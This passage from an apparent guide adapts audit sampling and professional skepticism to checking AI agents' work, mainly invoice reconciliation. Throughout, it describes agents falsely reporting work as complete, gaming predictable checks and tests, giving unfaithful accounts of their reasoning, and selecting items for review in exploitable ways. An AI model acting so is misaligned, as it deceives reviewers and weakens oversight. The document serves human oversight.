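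The same problem arises when the checker is a person. If the reviewer recognizes only 80% of the bad invoices in the sample, a 3% error rate will look like 2.4%, and the reviewer needs 124 checks instead of 99. A larger sample can make up for this only if the reviewer misses errors at random. It won't reveal a kind of error that the reviewer always overlooks.

### From accepted risk to sample size

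The audit risk model can be combined with the sampling formula. In its appendix, the PCAOB splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures and other tests miss a misstatement and the risk that the detailed tests also miss it. The table uses the PCAOB's figures for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 1. The last column converts them into the number of invoices to check at random, assuming that 3% is the smallest error rate that would matter.

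| Control risk | Risk that other tests miss it | Acceptable risk for detailed tests | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 99 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 76 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 53 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 37 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 23 |

A reviewer who trusts the controls can therefore do far fewer checks, so a mistake about the controls can leave the reviewer doing too few. Suppose the reviewer sees "all checks pass", puts control risk at 10% and checks 23 invoices. If the agent's script only counts the lines marked as reconciled, the real control risk is 100%. The 23 checks would miss a 3% error rate half the time, so the audit risk would be 50% while the reviewer believed it was 5%.

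### When the sample contains an error

An auditor has to project any errors found in a sample to the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. Since the sample covers one-twentieth of the items, the auditor projects a total of $60,000 and compares it with the tolerable misstatement. Correcting the $3,000 and accepting the rest would ignore most of the likely error.

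The FRC's standard lets an auditor treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after further work has given a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest of the population. When a reviewer points out a mistake, an agent will often explain it as a one-off, which wouldn't be enough under this rule.

If an auditor can't test a sampled item and has no suitable alternative test, the item counts as an error. A reviewer who can't find the purchase order for a sampled invoice should therefore not replace that invoice with one that is easier to check.

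Checking a few more invoices after finding an error, and accepting the work if they are clean, raises the risk of accepting work with too many errors. One error among 157 random checks supports an upper bound of 3% on the error rate only if the reviewer planned 157 checks from the beginning. Suppose the reviewer instead accepts the work after 99 clean checks, but extends the sample to 157 if there is one error among the 99, and accepts if the extra checks are clean. When the real error rate is 3%, this reviewer will accept the work 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a similar limit on its own guarantees, which no longer hold if someone chooses the rule under test after seeing the audit results.

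Small samples can also lead a reviewer to reject good work. If the real error rate is 1%, a reviewer who demands 99 clean checks will reject the work 63% of the time, even though 1% is well below the 3% limit. The PCAOB treats this as a problem of efficiency, because further testing would normally show that the work was acceptable. Accepting bad work is more serious because nobody may check it again.

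### Sampling by money value

Choosing invoices at random gives a $50 invoice the same chance of selection as a $50,000 one. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor instead draws a sample of individual dollars and tests the invoices that contain them, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected. GAO revised its examples of this method in the June 2026 edition of its manual.

For the $4,000,000 of invoices, the reviewer first calculates the interval between selected dollars:

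interval = tolerable error ÷ factor = $120,000 ÷ 3 = $40,000

The factor of 3 comes from the same arithmetic as the upper bound of 3 ÷ n and applies at 95% confidence when the reviewer expects no errors. Dividing the total by the interval gives 100 selections.

The reviewer then lists the invoices with a running total and picks a random starting point between 1 and 40,000, say 17,300. The sample is the invoices containing dollar 17,300, dollar 57,300, dollar 97,300 and so on. Any invoice of $40,000 or more is certain to be sampled, while a $2,000 invoice has a 5% chance and a $200 invoice a 0.5% chance. A very large invoice may contain two of the selected dollars, so the reviewer may have slightly fewer than 100 invoices to check.

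If all of them are right, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is below $120,000. Suppose instead one $2,000 invoice should have been $1,500. It is overstated by 25% and represents a $40,000 interval, so the projected error is $10,000. The usual upper bound rises to about $137,500, which is above the limit. A reviewer who expects a few errors therefore has to start with a smaller interval and test more invoices.

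The method is good at finding recorded amounts that are too high but poor at finding those that are too low. If the agent's software misreads a $5,000 invoice as $500, the invoice is a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. An invoice missing from the list can't be selected at all. The reviewer should at least take the amounts from the company's register rather than from the agent's results.

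### Where agent work doesn't fit

All these formulas assume that the reviewer samples at random from a population of items and that the errors worth finding are common enough for a sample to catch. The invoice job fits these assumptions unusually well, but many other jobs don't fit them.

An agent that writes one program or one market report doesn't produce a population of similar items to sample. A reviewer could sample the report's 80 factual claims, but its overall recommendation may still be bad. The reviewer could instead treat a long series of jobs as the population. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts judge answers that an automatic verifier has passed in pilot tasks. The method uses their judgments to choose a rule for releasing later answers without review, and limits the chance of choosing a rule whose error rate is too high. This guarantee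 requires the tasks to be independent and come from the same source, so it could fail if the company changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of work.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) avoids that assumption. An AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score, and an auditor reviews some of them and corrects any errors. The aim is to keep the share of uncorrected errors below a target with as few reviews as possible, whatever order the errors come in. The guarantee applies over the long run, so it gives little assurance about any one important decision.

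Sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors, even in a large population. Suppose one of the 2,000 postings sent money to a fraudster's account. A random sample of 99 has a 5% chance of including it, and the reviewer would need to check 1,900 postings for a 95% chance. Automatically comparing every payee's account number with the approved list would be much more likely to find it.

Errors also tend to cluster. If the agent skipped a batch, the 60 unopened invoices may be consecutive in the register. This doesn't affect a sample of 100 invoices picked separately at random, which has about a 96% chance of including at least one skipped invoice. But a single run of 100 consecutive invoices would overlap with the skipped batch only about 8% of the time. The FRC's standard warns against samples of consecutive items for this reason. It also suggests that when errors share a feature, such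 as a location or a period, the auditor may test every item with that feature. If two errors in the sample come from the same supplier, the reviewer should check all of that supplier's invoices.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

A sample loses much of its value if the agent can predict it. An agent that knows which invoices the reviewer will check could handle those more carefully, much as coding agents wrote different programs when they could run the tests. The easiest precaution is to draw the sample after the agent can no longer change its work.

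The reviewer also shouldn't ask an agent to make the selection. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four models a policy of sending about 1% of customer requests, selected at random, to human review. Each request had a long identifier made of digits and letters. From 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol selected 9, close to the target. But it selected 5 of the 6 requests with the lowest identifiers, and most of its other choices depended on the last few characters of the identifier. From a second set of 1,008, it selected 17, all from the 18 requests with the lowest identifiers.

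Anyone who knew this rule and could choose an identifier could avoid review, and the selection rate would still look normal. The other models selected too few. In the first set, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two and GPT-6 Luna four. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, none of them selected anything.

When the prompt included a random number for each request, the models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of the numbers were low enough to call for a review, so the test is weak evidence of how reliably the models would handle rare selections. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code. For the invoice job, the reviewer can do this in a spreadsheet, without involving an agent.

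### Testing every item by machine

Auditors developed sampling largely because checking items by hand is slow. If a computer can run a check with almost no effort, the reviewer can apply it to every item, and this is one of the cases in which the PCAOB suggests testing everything. A script that the reviewer controls can compare prices and also look for duplicate postings and unapproved payees.

Testing everything removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the test can still be wrong. The script can't decide whether a delivery charge is reasonable, or whether "12 cases" on an invoice means the same as "144 units" on the order. A person should judge those, and sampling is still useful here because a reviewer's time is limited.

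OpenAI took a similar approach in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a second set of coding problems, SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the full set. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks.

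The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the 34.1% figure is accurate only if the filter missed nothing among the other 445. They could have tested this by reviewing a random sample of those 445. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* describes the same idea for systems that search a large collection and exclude most of it. Auditors can sample the excluded items to estimate what the system missed.

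The invoice reviewer could do the same. Suppose the script flags 60 invoices and passes 1,940. The reviewer examines all 60, then checks 60 random invoices from the 1,940. If all of those are correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 95 of the passed invoices are wrong. That limit may be too high, and checking 300 without finding an error would lower it to 20.

The agent's own doubts can help direct the checks. Suppose the agent marks 200 invoices as uncertain and 1,800 as certain, and the reviewer checks 50 random invoices from each group. If 10 of the uncertain invoices are wrong and 1 of the certain ones is, the estimated total is 76 errors (200 × 10/50 + 1,800 × 1/50), or 3.8%. Dividing 11 errors by 100 checks would give 11%, because uncertain invoices make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. If the agent is a poor judge of its own work, the grouping is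 less useful, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that such an estimate is still valid because it depends on random selection within each group.

Reviewers can also use sampling to test whether people still understand the work they have delegated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select contributions to an AI company's research and question the staff responsible, who must explain them without help from AI. If the staff can't, they must stop work on that contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until they can. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure with 99% probability. A few audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single contribution that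 nobody understood.

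## Professional skepticism and the reviewer's attitude

A reviewer can choose sound records and a proper sample and still misjudge the result. The reviewer also has to decide how likely an error was in the first place and whether an odd log entry is worth another hour of work. Auditing standards therefore require an attitude, which auditors call professional skepticism, as well as procedures.

### What the standards ask for

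In AS 1000, the PCAOB defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. The definition in ISA 200, which IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) quotes, adds being alert to conditions that may indicate a misstatement. The PCAOB includes that alertness in a list of what a skeptical auditor does:

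- evaluates evidence objectively, whether it supports or contradicts what managers assert
- stays alert to signs of error or fraud
- doesn't settle for evidence that is less than persuasive
- doesn't assume that management is honest or dishonest
- considers possible bias, including the auditor's own

The IAASB accepts that there is no single way to demonstrate skepticism, and its recently revised standards tie skepticism to particular tasks. Under its new fraud standard, ISA 240 (Revised), auditors must not design their tests to favor evidence that supports managers or to avoid evidence that may contradict them. Under the revised standard on going concern, which covers whether a company can stay in business, auditors must consider evidence on both sides, though they don't have to search every possible source. They must also consider whether managers' judgments, even if each is reasonable,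 together suggest bias.

An agent's judgments can form a pattern too. Suppose the invoice agent treats a one-cent difference as a match, assumes that a missing purchase order is a filing error, and reads a blurred price as the price in the company's order. Each choice is defensible, but all three reduce the number of mismatches the agent has to handle. A reviewer who considers them separately would probably accept them all.

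### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Researchers disagree about what a skeptical auditor should assume before seeing any evidence. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, distinguish neutrality, in which auditors neither believe nor disbelieve managers, from presumptive doubt, in which they assume some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise.

The PCAOB requires auditors to be neutral, assuming neither honesty nor dishonesty. Hurtt (2010) similarly defines skepticism as a tendency to put off a conclusion until the evidence sufficiently favors one explanation over the others. The duty to be skeptical is older than AS 1000, which replaced a group of standards that already included it (Federal Register, 2024).

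Much of the research measures something closer to presumptive doubt. In *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, Nolder and Kadous (2018) explain that researchers, following Nelson (2009), commonly count auditors as more skeptical if they rate the risk of misstatement higher or demand more evidence. They see a gap between this idea of skepticism and the one regulators hold. On such a measure, an auditor who demands unnecessary evidence from an honest client counts as more skeptical.

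*Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, an article in the University of New South Wales's BusinessThink, describes the audit profession as moving from neutrality to presumptive doubt. The standards have moved only part of the way. When the IAASB revised its fraud standard, some respondents asked it to require a "suspicious mindset". The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains that it declined, and also rejected stronger verbs such as "challenge", to avoid blurring the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, which investigates suspected wrongdoing.

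A reviewer's initial attitude matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose one reviewer starts with a 0.70 probability that the agent did all 2,000 invoices and a more doubtful one starts with 0.40. If both see only the final report, with the likelihood ratio of 1.4 assumed earlier, they end at 0.77 and 0.48. If both see a record with a ratio of 49.5, they end at 0.99 and 0.97. A neutral reviewer shouldn't draw a conclusion from evidence as weak as the final report alone.

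A more doubtful reviewer also needs more evidence. If both reviewers want to be 95% sure before accepting the work, the one who starts at 0.70 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 8, while the one who starts at 0.40 needs about 28.5.

The dispute is easier to settle for agents than for managers. An auditor can't look up how often a particular chief executive lies, but researchers have measured how often specific models report unfinished work as finished. A reviewer with figures for similar work should start from them. Those figures may justify considerable doubt about a long document review and much less about a short task that the agent usually completes.

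### The permission to accept documents as genuine

The same disagreement has appeared in practice over one sentence in the international standards. Under the old fraud standard, which the AUASB still has in its Australian edition, auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they have reason to believe the contrary. If something makes an auditor believe that a document is false, or that someone has changed its terms without disclosing it, the auditor must investigate.

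Guidance in ISA 200, in the edition reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, allows auditors to accept documents as genuine but requires them to consider how reliable the documents are. It calls for particular care, for example, when there are signs of fraud risk and the only support for a material amount is a single document of a kind that is easy to falsify.

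In a February 2024 draft, the IAASB proposed deleting the sentence from the fraud standard. Accounting firms and professional bodies that replied generally feared that readers would think the deletion created a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators that replied generally supported the deletion and wanted the IAASB to remove the permission from ISA 200 as well.

The IAASB approved the deletion in March 2025, when all 16 members voted for the revised standard. It reasoned that the rule should focus on what an auditor does when a document looks wrong. Auditors still don't have to design tests to find such documents. So the deletion removes a reassurance more than it adds work, and the firms worried mainly about how others would read it. The new standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, which means the 2027 audit for companies that use the calendar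 year.

The IAASB left ISA 200 to the team revising the evidence standards. In an April 2026 update, the Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, noted that keeping the permission in ISA 200 had raised concerns about how much skepticism auditors owe in general (PIOB, 2026). It added that some major scandals had involved auditors who failed to deal properly with falsified documents, and that the public now expected audits to include some work on that risk. The forged bank letter at Parmalat is an older example.

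The PIOB welcomed the IAASB's plan to replace the permission with wording about the work expected of auditors. The August 2026 drafts would remove the permission from ISA 200, according to the AUASB. They would also clarify that an auditor need not consider the authenticity of every record. The permission stays in ISA 200 unless the IAASB adopts the change.

The same limit makes sense for a reviewer with a folder of supplier statements that the agent saved. Authenticating all of them would take too long, and most don't support a large correction. But if one statement is the only support for the biggest correction, the reviewer should ask the supplier for it directly. The older guidance that Chartered Accountants Ireland reproduces suggests two ways to investigate a doubtful document, confirming it with the third party and using an expert.

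### After one false statement

Suppose the agent's log records that invoice 712 matched purchase order 5530, and the reviewer finds no order 5530 in the purchasing system. The agent may have mistyped 5503, someone may have deleted the order since, or the agent may have invented the match.

Paragraph .29 of AS 1105 would require an auditor to resolve the inconsistency and determine its effect on the rest of the audit. Correcting invoice 712 resolves the inconsistency, but the reviewer still has to work out what else the error affects.

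The international fraud standard is stricter about small cases. The IAASB rejected some respondents' request that auditors stay alert only for fraud that could be material, because an auditor can't tell whether a suspected fraud is material before understanding it. IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* explains that the auditor may set aside a "clearly inconsequential" case only after looking into it. Auditors must also investigate inconsistent answers to their questions, including conflicting answers from people in the same group. A reviewer who gets two different explanations of order 5530 from the same agent has another inconsistency to resolve.

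A single false statement can say a lot about the others if they share a cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the agent's runs are careful, with 2% of the log entries false, and 20% are careless, with 30% false. Before checking anything, the reviewer should expect 7.6% of entries to be false (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3). A randomly chosen entry then turns out to be false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this was a careless run rises from 20% to 79%:

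0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.79

After finding that a randomly chosen entry is false, the reviewer should raise the expected share of false entries among the others from 7.6% to about 24%. If the entry had been true, the expected share would have fallen only to 6.2%. Because a false entry changes the estimate much more than a true one, it makes sense that auditors have to reconsider other evidence after a failure but can't relax much after a success.

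Even at 24%, most of the remaining entries are probably right, so throwing out the whole job would waste them. The reviewer needs to identify which evidence depended on the agent's word. The accounting system's posting history still establishes that the 37 corrections exist. The log and the check script's output lose most of their weight as evidence, and the reviewer needs to compare the saved supplier statements afresh with the suppliers' own versions.

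The sample should grow too. In the PCAOB's figures from the previous section, a reviewer who put both control risk and the risk that other tests miss an error at 50% needed 53 random checks. If both estimates relied on the agent's log or script, they no longer hold, and the reviewer again needs 99.

### When a check is worth its cost

Skepticism doesn't tell a reviewer to check everything, since checking uses time that the reviewer could spend elsewhere. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a check with its cost. Check when:

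p × L × d > c

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. That expected saving is the chance that the work contains an error, times the loss if the error gets through, times the chance that the check catches it. If there is a 10% chance of an error that would cost $5,000, and the check catches 90% of such errors, the check is worth up to $450 (0.1 × $5,000 × 0.9).

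d can matter as much as p. Rerunning the agent's own check script might catch only 5% of errors, because the script reads the agent's results file. In the same example, that check is worth $25, no matter how worried the reviewer is.

A reviewer can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that an error remains falls from 10% to about 1.1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91). A second check that is equally good and misses errors independently of the first is then worth about $49. A check that tends to miss the same errors as the first is worth less.

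Finding a falsehood, by contrast, makes further checks more valuable. In the example of invoice 712, it raised the chance that the next entry was false from 7.6% to 24%. If a false entry would cost $5,000, the value of a check that catches 90% of false entries would rise from $342 to about $1,080. This is consistent with the auditor's duty to do more work after finding a falsehood.

A reviewer can use the same method to choose a sample size. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 3% of the invoices are wrong, which would cost $5,000 in total, and otherwise all of them are right. Checking an invoice takes three minutes, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. The sample only needs to include one wrong invoice, because the reviewer would then have the whole job redone at no extra cost.

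| Random checks | Chance of catching the problem | Expected saving | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 50% | $252 | $46 | $206 |
| 67 | 87% | $435 | $134 | $301 |
| 99 | 95% | $475 | $198 | $277 |
| 157 | 99% | $496 | $314 | $182 |

The net benefit is highest at 67 checks, because each check after that saves less than the $2 it costs. Reaching 95% confidence takes 99 checks, and the last 32 cost more than they save. If the loss were $50,000, the best number would be 142, more than 95% confidence requires. The 95% level is a convention, and a reviewer who can estimate the loss may do better without it.

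Time is often the tighter limit. Suppose the reviewer has three jobs like this one and five hours, enough for 100 invoice checks. Making 33 checks on each job would save about $950 on average, while making 99 checks on a single job would save about $475. When agents finish work faster than people can review it, light checks on every job are usually better than a thorough check of one, provided the jobs carry similar risks.

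The rule's inputs are estimates, so a reviewer who wants to finish early can find a reason to lower p. The rule also compares averages, which suits many small losses but not a loss that would ruin the company. The $5,000 has to include harm that never appears in the accounts, such as sending a customer's data to the wrong address.

Auditors aren't free to use the rule this way because other people rely on their opinion. The IAASB repeats in its fraud standard that the inherent limits of an audit don't justify accepting less than persuasive evidence. A reviewer whose mistakes would harm customers or suppliers should include those people's losses in L, or do a minimum amount of checking whatever the calculation gives.

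### Why skepticism wears off

In the $450 example, a check finds an error only 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). If each check costs $200, 100 checks cost $20,000 and save $45,000 on average, but about 91 of them find nothing. A supervisor who judges each check by its result would consider those 91 wasted. A reviewer who knows this will be tempted to check less, even though every check was justified when the reviewer made it.

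The IAASB has treated pressures of this kind separately. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, which Schaefer and Brazel wrote for a project with the board, summarizes research from 2013 to 2015 and begins with incentives and time. A fair supervisor would ask whether p, L and d were sensible when the reviewer made the decision, and would apply the same test to a skipped check even if the work later turned out to be fine.

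In the UNSW article, Harding argues that people develop a disposition to trust over a lifetime, as others repeatedly respect their vulnerability, so skepticism goes "against the grain". Khan adds that auditors don't always notice how the client's surroundings influence them. Accounting researchers call the effect of close relationships with managers a trust threat, and some studies have found that auditors who trust a client's managers become less skeptical.

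IFAC's *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III* concludes that experience generally makes auditors more skeptical. Traits such as a questioning mind or a tendency toward presumptive doubt predict auditors' skeptical judgments, and auditors with more integrity and fortitude hold their position better when they disagree with managers. But the experience of a person who uses the same agent every day is mostly like long experience with one client, which is different from experience across many audits.

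That long experience may contain little evidence. If a reviewer accepted 20 jobs after reading only the final reports, those acceptances don't show how many jobs were wrong. If the reviewer checked all 20 properly and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad jobs is still 14%. The IAASB had a similar concern when it removed the old fraud standard's reference to auditors' past experience of managers' honesty. Some respondents objected to the removal because the reference reminded auditors to set that experience aside. The board thought the reference could distract auditors from the current audit, which they should approach with a "fresh pair of eyes".

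People can review AI work critically when they have the knowledge and the time. The software maintainers in the METR study described earlier did so, but they were experts judging code for their own projects. Someone who delegated the work because they lacked the skill or the time to do it is less equipped to review it critically.

Two habits would make a reviewer's skepticism less dependent on mood. The reviewer can decide how many invoices to check before reading the agent's report, so that a confident summary doesn't lead them to check fewer. A colleague can also plant ten wrong results among the items to be checked and remove them afterward, which gives the reviewer something to find in a long run of correct invoices. If the reviewer catches six, the detection rate d is about 0.6, and the check valued at $450 is worth only $300. This is a rough estimate, because a reviewer who really catches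 85% of errors would still find six or fewer of the ten about 5% of the time.

Software can do some of the checking, but the reviewer still has to judge what it finds. According to the IAASB, guidance in the revised fraud standard suggests that automated tools can strengthen skepticism by analyzing large data sets and picking out unusual trends, but that they don't replace skepticism.

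## Where an agent differs from a company's management

Agents differ from managers, and reviewers from auditors, in at least ten ways that matter to audit practice.

| Difference | Audit practice it affects | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent faces no legal penalty for a false report | Written representations | Weakens it |
| An agent's account of its reasoning may be a reconstruction | Inquiry, especially about intentions | Weakens it |
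| Delegated tasks often lack written criteria | Testing assertions | Weakens it |
| An agent may do something irreversible before anyone reviews it | Testing after the event | Weakens it |
| The reviewer set the task and wants it finished | The auditor's independence | Weakens it |
| Copies of an agent can repeat one error | Judging how far an error extends | Mostly weakens it |
| Training can reward evidence for passing review | All evidence the agent produces | Weakens it |
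| Software can record the whole run | Inspection and observation | Strengthens it |
| The reviewer can repeat the run and question the agent many times | Re-performance and inquiry | Strengthens it |
| A program can test every item | Sampling | Strengthens it |

### Penalties for a false statement

Managers who sign false statements risk their own money and freedom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must personally certify its financial reports. An officer who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

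HealthSouth, one of the largest US healthcare providers, overstated its earnings by at least about $1.4 billion from 1999 onward, according to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*. Two former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the SEC sued them for knowingly signing false financial statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Sues Two Former HealthSouth Finance Chiefs*. Accounting Today's *SEC Bans Former HealthSouth Exec from Practice* reports that a more junior executive, assistant controller Kenneth Livesay, received five years of probation and a $10,000 fine, and had to forfeit $750,000.

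Fraud was a crime throughout, so penalties don't prevent every false statement. But they give managers a reason to question their staff before signing, and to refuse to sign if the answers are poor. An agent has nothing comparable at stake. Its developer may retrain a model that makes false reports, but retraining affects only later versions and may teach them to write false reports that are harder to detect.

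The people who use the agent's work can still be held legally accountable. Brömme leaves legal accountability with human officers or the company, even when agents fill most of an organization's roles. A finance director who relies on the invoice agent and then signs a representation letter has adopted the agent's claim of completeness. The director should therefore read "All 2,000 reconciled" as a draft of a statement they will have to sign.

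### What an agent did and why it did it

An agent's explanation may have little connection with how it reached its result. Managers can also misremember why they did something, and psychologists have found that people sometimes invent plausible reasons for their own choices. But managers usually took part in the decision and may have notes from the time.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the calculations inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it got there, it gave an incorrect explanation, describing the method taught in school of carrying the 1.

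In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as an answer the user seemed to prefer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Keyword searches found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their answers to the user, so a reviewer who reads only final reports may miss many of these acknowledgments. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they must rely on proxies that may disagree.

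Models may be unable to answer some questions about themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal calculations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, none did better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier that read the same internal values detected the changes with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model trained specifically for this task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

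Other results are more encouraging. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers planted concepts in the internal calculations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the models noticed them about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model's accounts of its own decisions became much more accurate as it trained on the decision task, even though nobody had trained it to give those accounts. So models may get better at describing themselves, but a reviewer can't yet treat their descriptions as sufficient evidence.

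This matters less for an agent's account of its actions. The model can reread its commands and their results while it works, unless a summary has replaced them, so it can look up which invoices it opened. The account may still be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that coding agents' reports drifted toward their stated plans as the work departed from them. But a reviewer can check the account against a record of the commands, whereas no record shows why the agent treated a price as a match. If the reason matters, the reviewer can test it, for example by giving the agent the same invoice with a difference of $1 instead of one cent and seeing whether the result changes.

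### Tasks without written criteria

Zhao notes that under the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence will be available. If not, the practitioner can decline.

People delegating work to agents often skip this step. An instruction such as "clean up the supplier file" doesn't specify whether two entries with slightly different names are duplicates. The agent has to decide, and the reviewer may realize what the instruction should have included only after seeing the result. By then it is tempting to choose criteria that excuse whatever the agent did.

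Writing the criteria down doesn't remove every difficulty. Zhao points out that records can't show whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information." But having the agent list the rules it intends to apply before it starts takes little effort, and the reviewer can correct that list much faster than 2,000 results.

### Actions that nobody can undo

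Auditors usually test transactions after they have happened. If a company paid a false bill in March, the auditor checks whether the accounts describe the payment correctly and isn't expected to recover the money. But a reviewer of an agent often wants to prevent the harm.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 355,942 actions in records of real coding sessions. Of these, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with all its contents or overwriting a shared code history. That is an average of about one for every five sessions. Some were probably harmless, such as deleting temporary files, but the patterns would miss other irreversible acts, such as emailing a price list to the wrong supplier.

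Checking more items afterward won't help here, so the reviewer needs a control that stops the agent before it acts. The invoice agent can post corrections freely, because a later entry can reverse them, but the company should hold the resulting payments until the reviewer has finished.

### A reviewer who wants the job finished

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 according to who controls the auditor. Grade 0 covers reviews by the agent or its operators, and grade 1 covers reviews by a second team under the same management. Grade 2 covers reviews by an outside firm that the company pays, such as an ordinary financial auditor. Grade 3 requires a third party, such as a regulator, to appoint and pay the auditor.

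They also grade the evidence and the technology that the auditor and the agent share, and the lowest of the three grades applies to the whole audit. A person who set up the invoice agent and checks its work therefore gets 0, however good the evidence is. This is too harsh for people who check work for their own use. A shop owner who would lose money from a wrong correction, for example, has good reason to look for one.

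The conflict is more serious when a missed error would hurt someone other than the reviewer, for example when a consultant has promised the agent's work to a client by Friday. The reviewer's own vague instructions may also have caused the error, and correcting it would then mean admitting that. A colleague who didn't write the instructions and has no deadline could check some of the work instead.

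### One error in many copies

Twenty clerks will usually make different mistakes, but twenty copies of an agent may all read a price per dozen as a price per unit. Suppose each of 20 jobs has a 5% chance of a serious misreading. On average one job will be bad, whether or not the copies share their mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 36% chance that all 20 jobs are sound (0.95²⁰). If the copies share every mistake, there is a 95% chance that all 20 are sound and a 5% chance that all 20 are bad.

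Copies of an agent can share the same fault, so a company could use the agent for a long time without trouble and then have the same trouble everywhere at once. Comparing the copies' answers wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would tend to make the same errors. But a thorough check of one job is also good evidence about the others, and correcting one instruction may fix them all.

### Recording and repeating the work

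Auditors have to work with the records a company kept, but an agent's harness can record every command and result. A program can then search that record for problems that the outcome doesn't reveal. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of a coding agent's run into nine types and flags patterns such as repeated searches and skipped checks. Two agents may both deliver code that passes its tests even though only one checked it.

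A record can be genuine and still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that regularly read 3,413 public web addresses and stored a hash of each page. It excluded 82 addresses because it might not have read the whole page, and for 74 of them the reading had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Similarly, a harness may record that an agent opened an invoice when the tool gave the agent only the first 20 lines. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record state whether the reading finished, what group of items it came from, and what it left out.

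A reviewer can often rerun what an agent did, but nobody can rerun a company's financial year. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) examines agents that answered questions by running a simulation program. It reports that the researchers rebuilt the input files from the logs and reran all 11,007 simulations. In 5,009 runs, they compared the last simulation's new output with the stored one. The two were identical in 4,971 runs and differed only in line order in the other 38.

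They could then locate each failure by asking whether any simulation had produced the right value, whether the agent had seen it, and whether the agent had used it in the answer. For an invoice, a reviewer could ask whether the software extracted the right price, whether it reached the model, and whether the agent acted on it.

Repeating an agent's commands doesn't repeat the model's decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it receives the same input twice. A reviewer can use this variation to look for errors by running the agent five times, restoring a copy of the accounting system to its original state before each run. If the agent misreads a blurred invoice 30% of the time, there is about an 83% chance that the five results won't all match (1 − 0.3⁵ − 0.7⁵). If it misreads the invoice every time, the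 results will all match and the reviewer won't detect the error this way.

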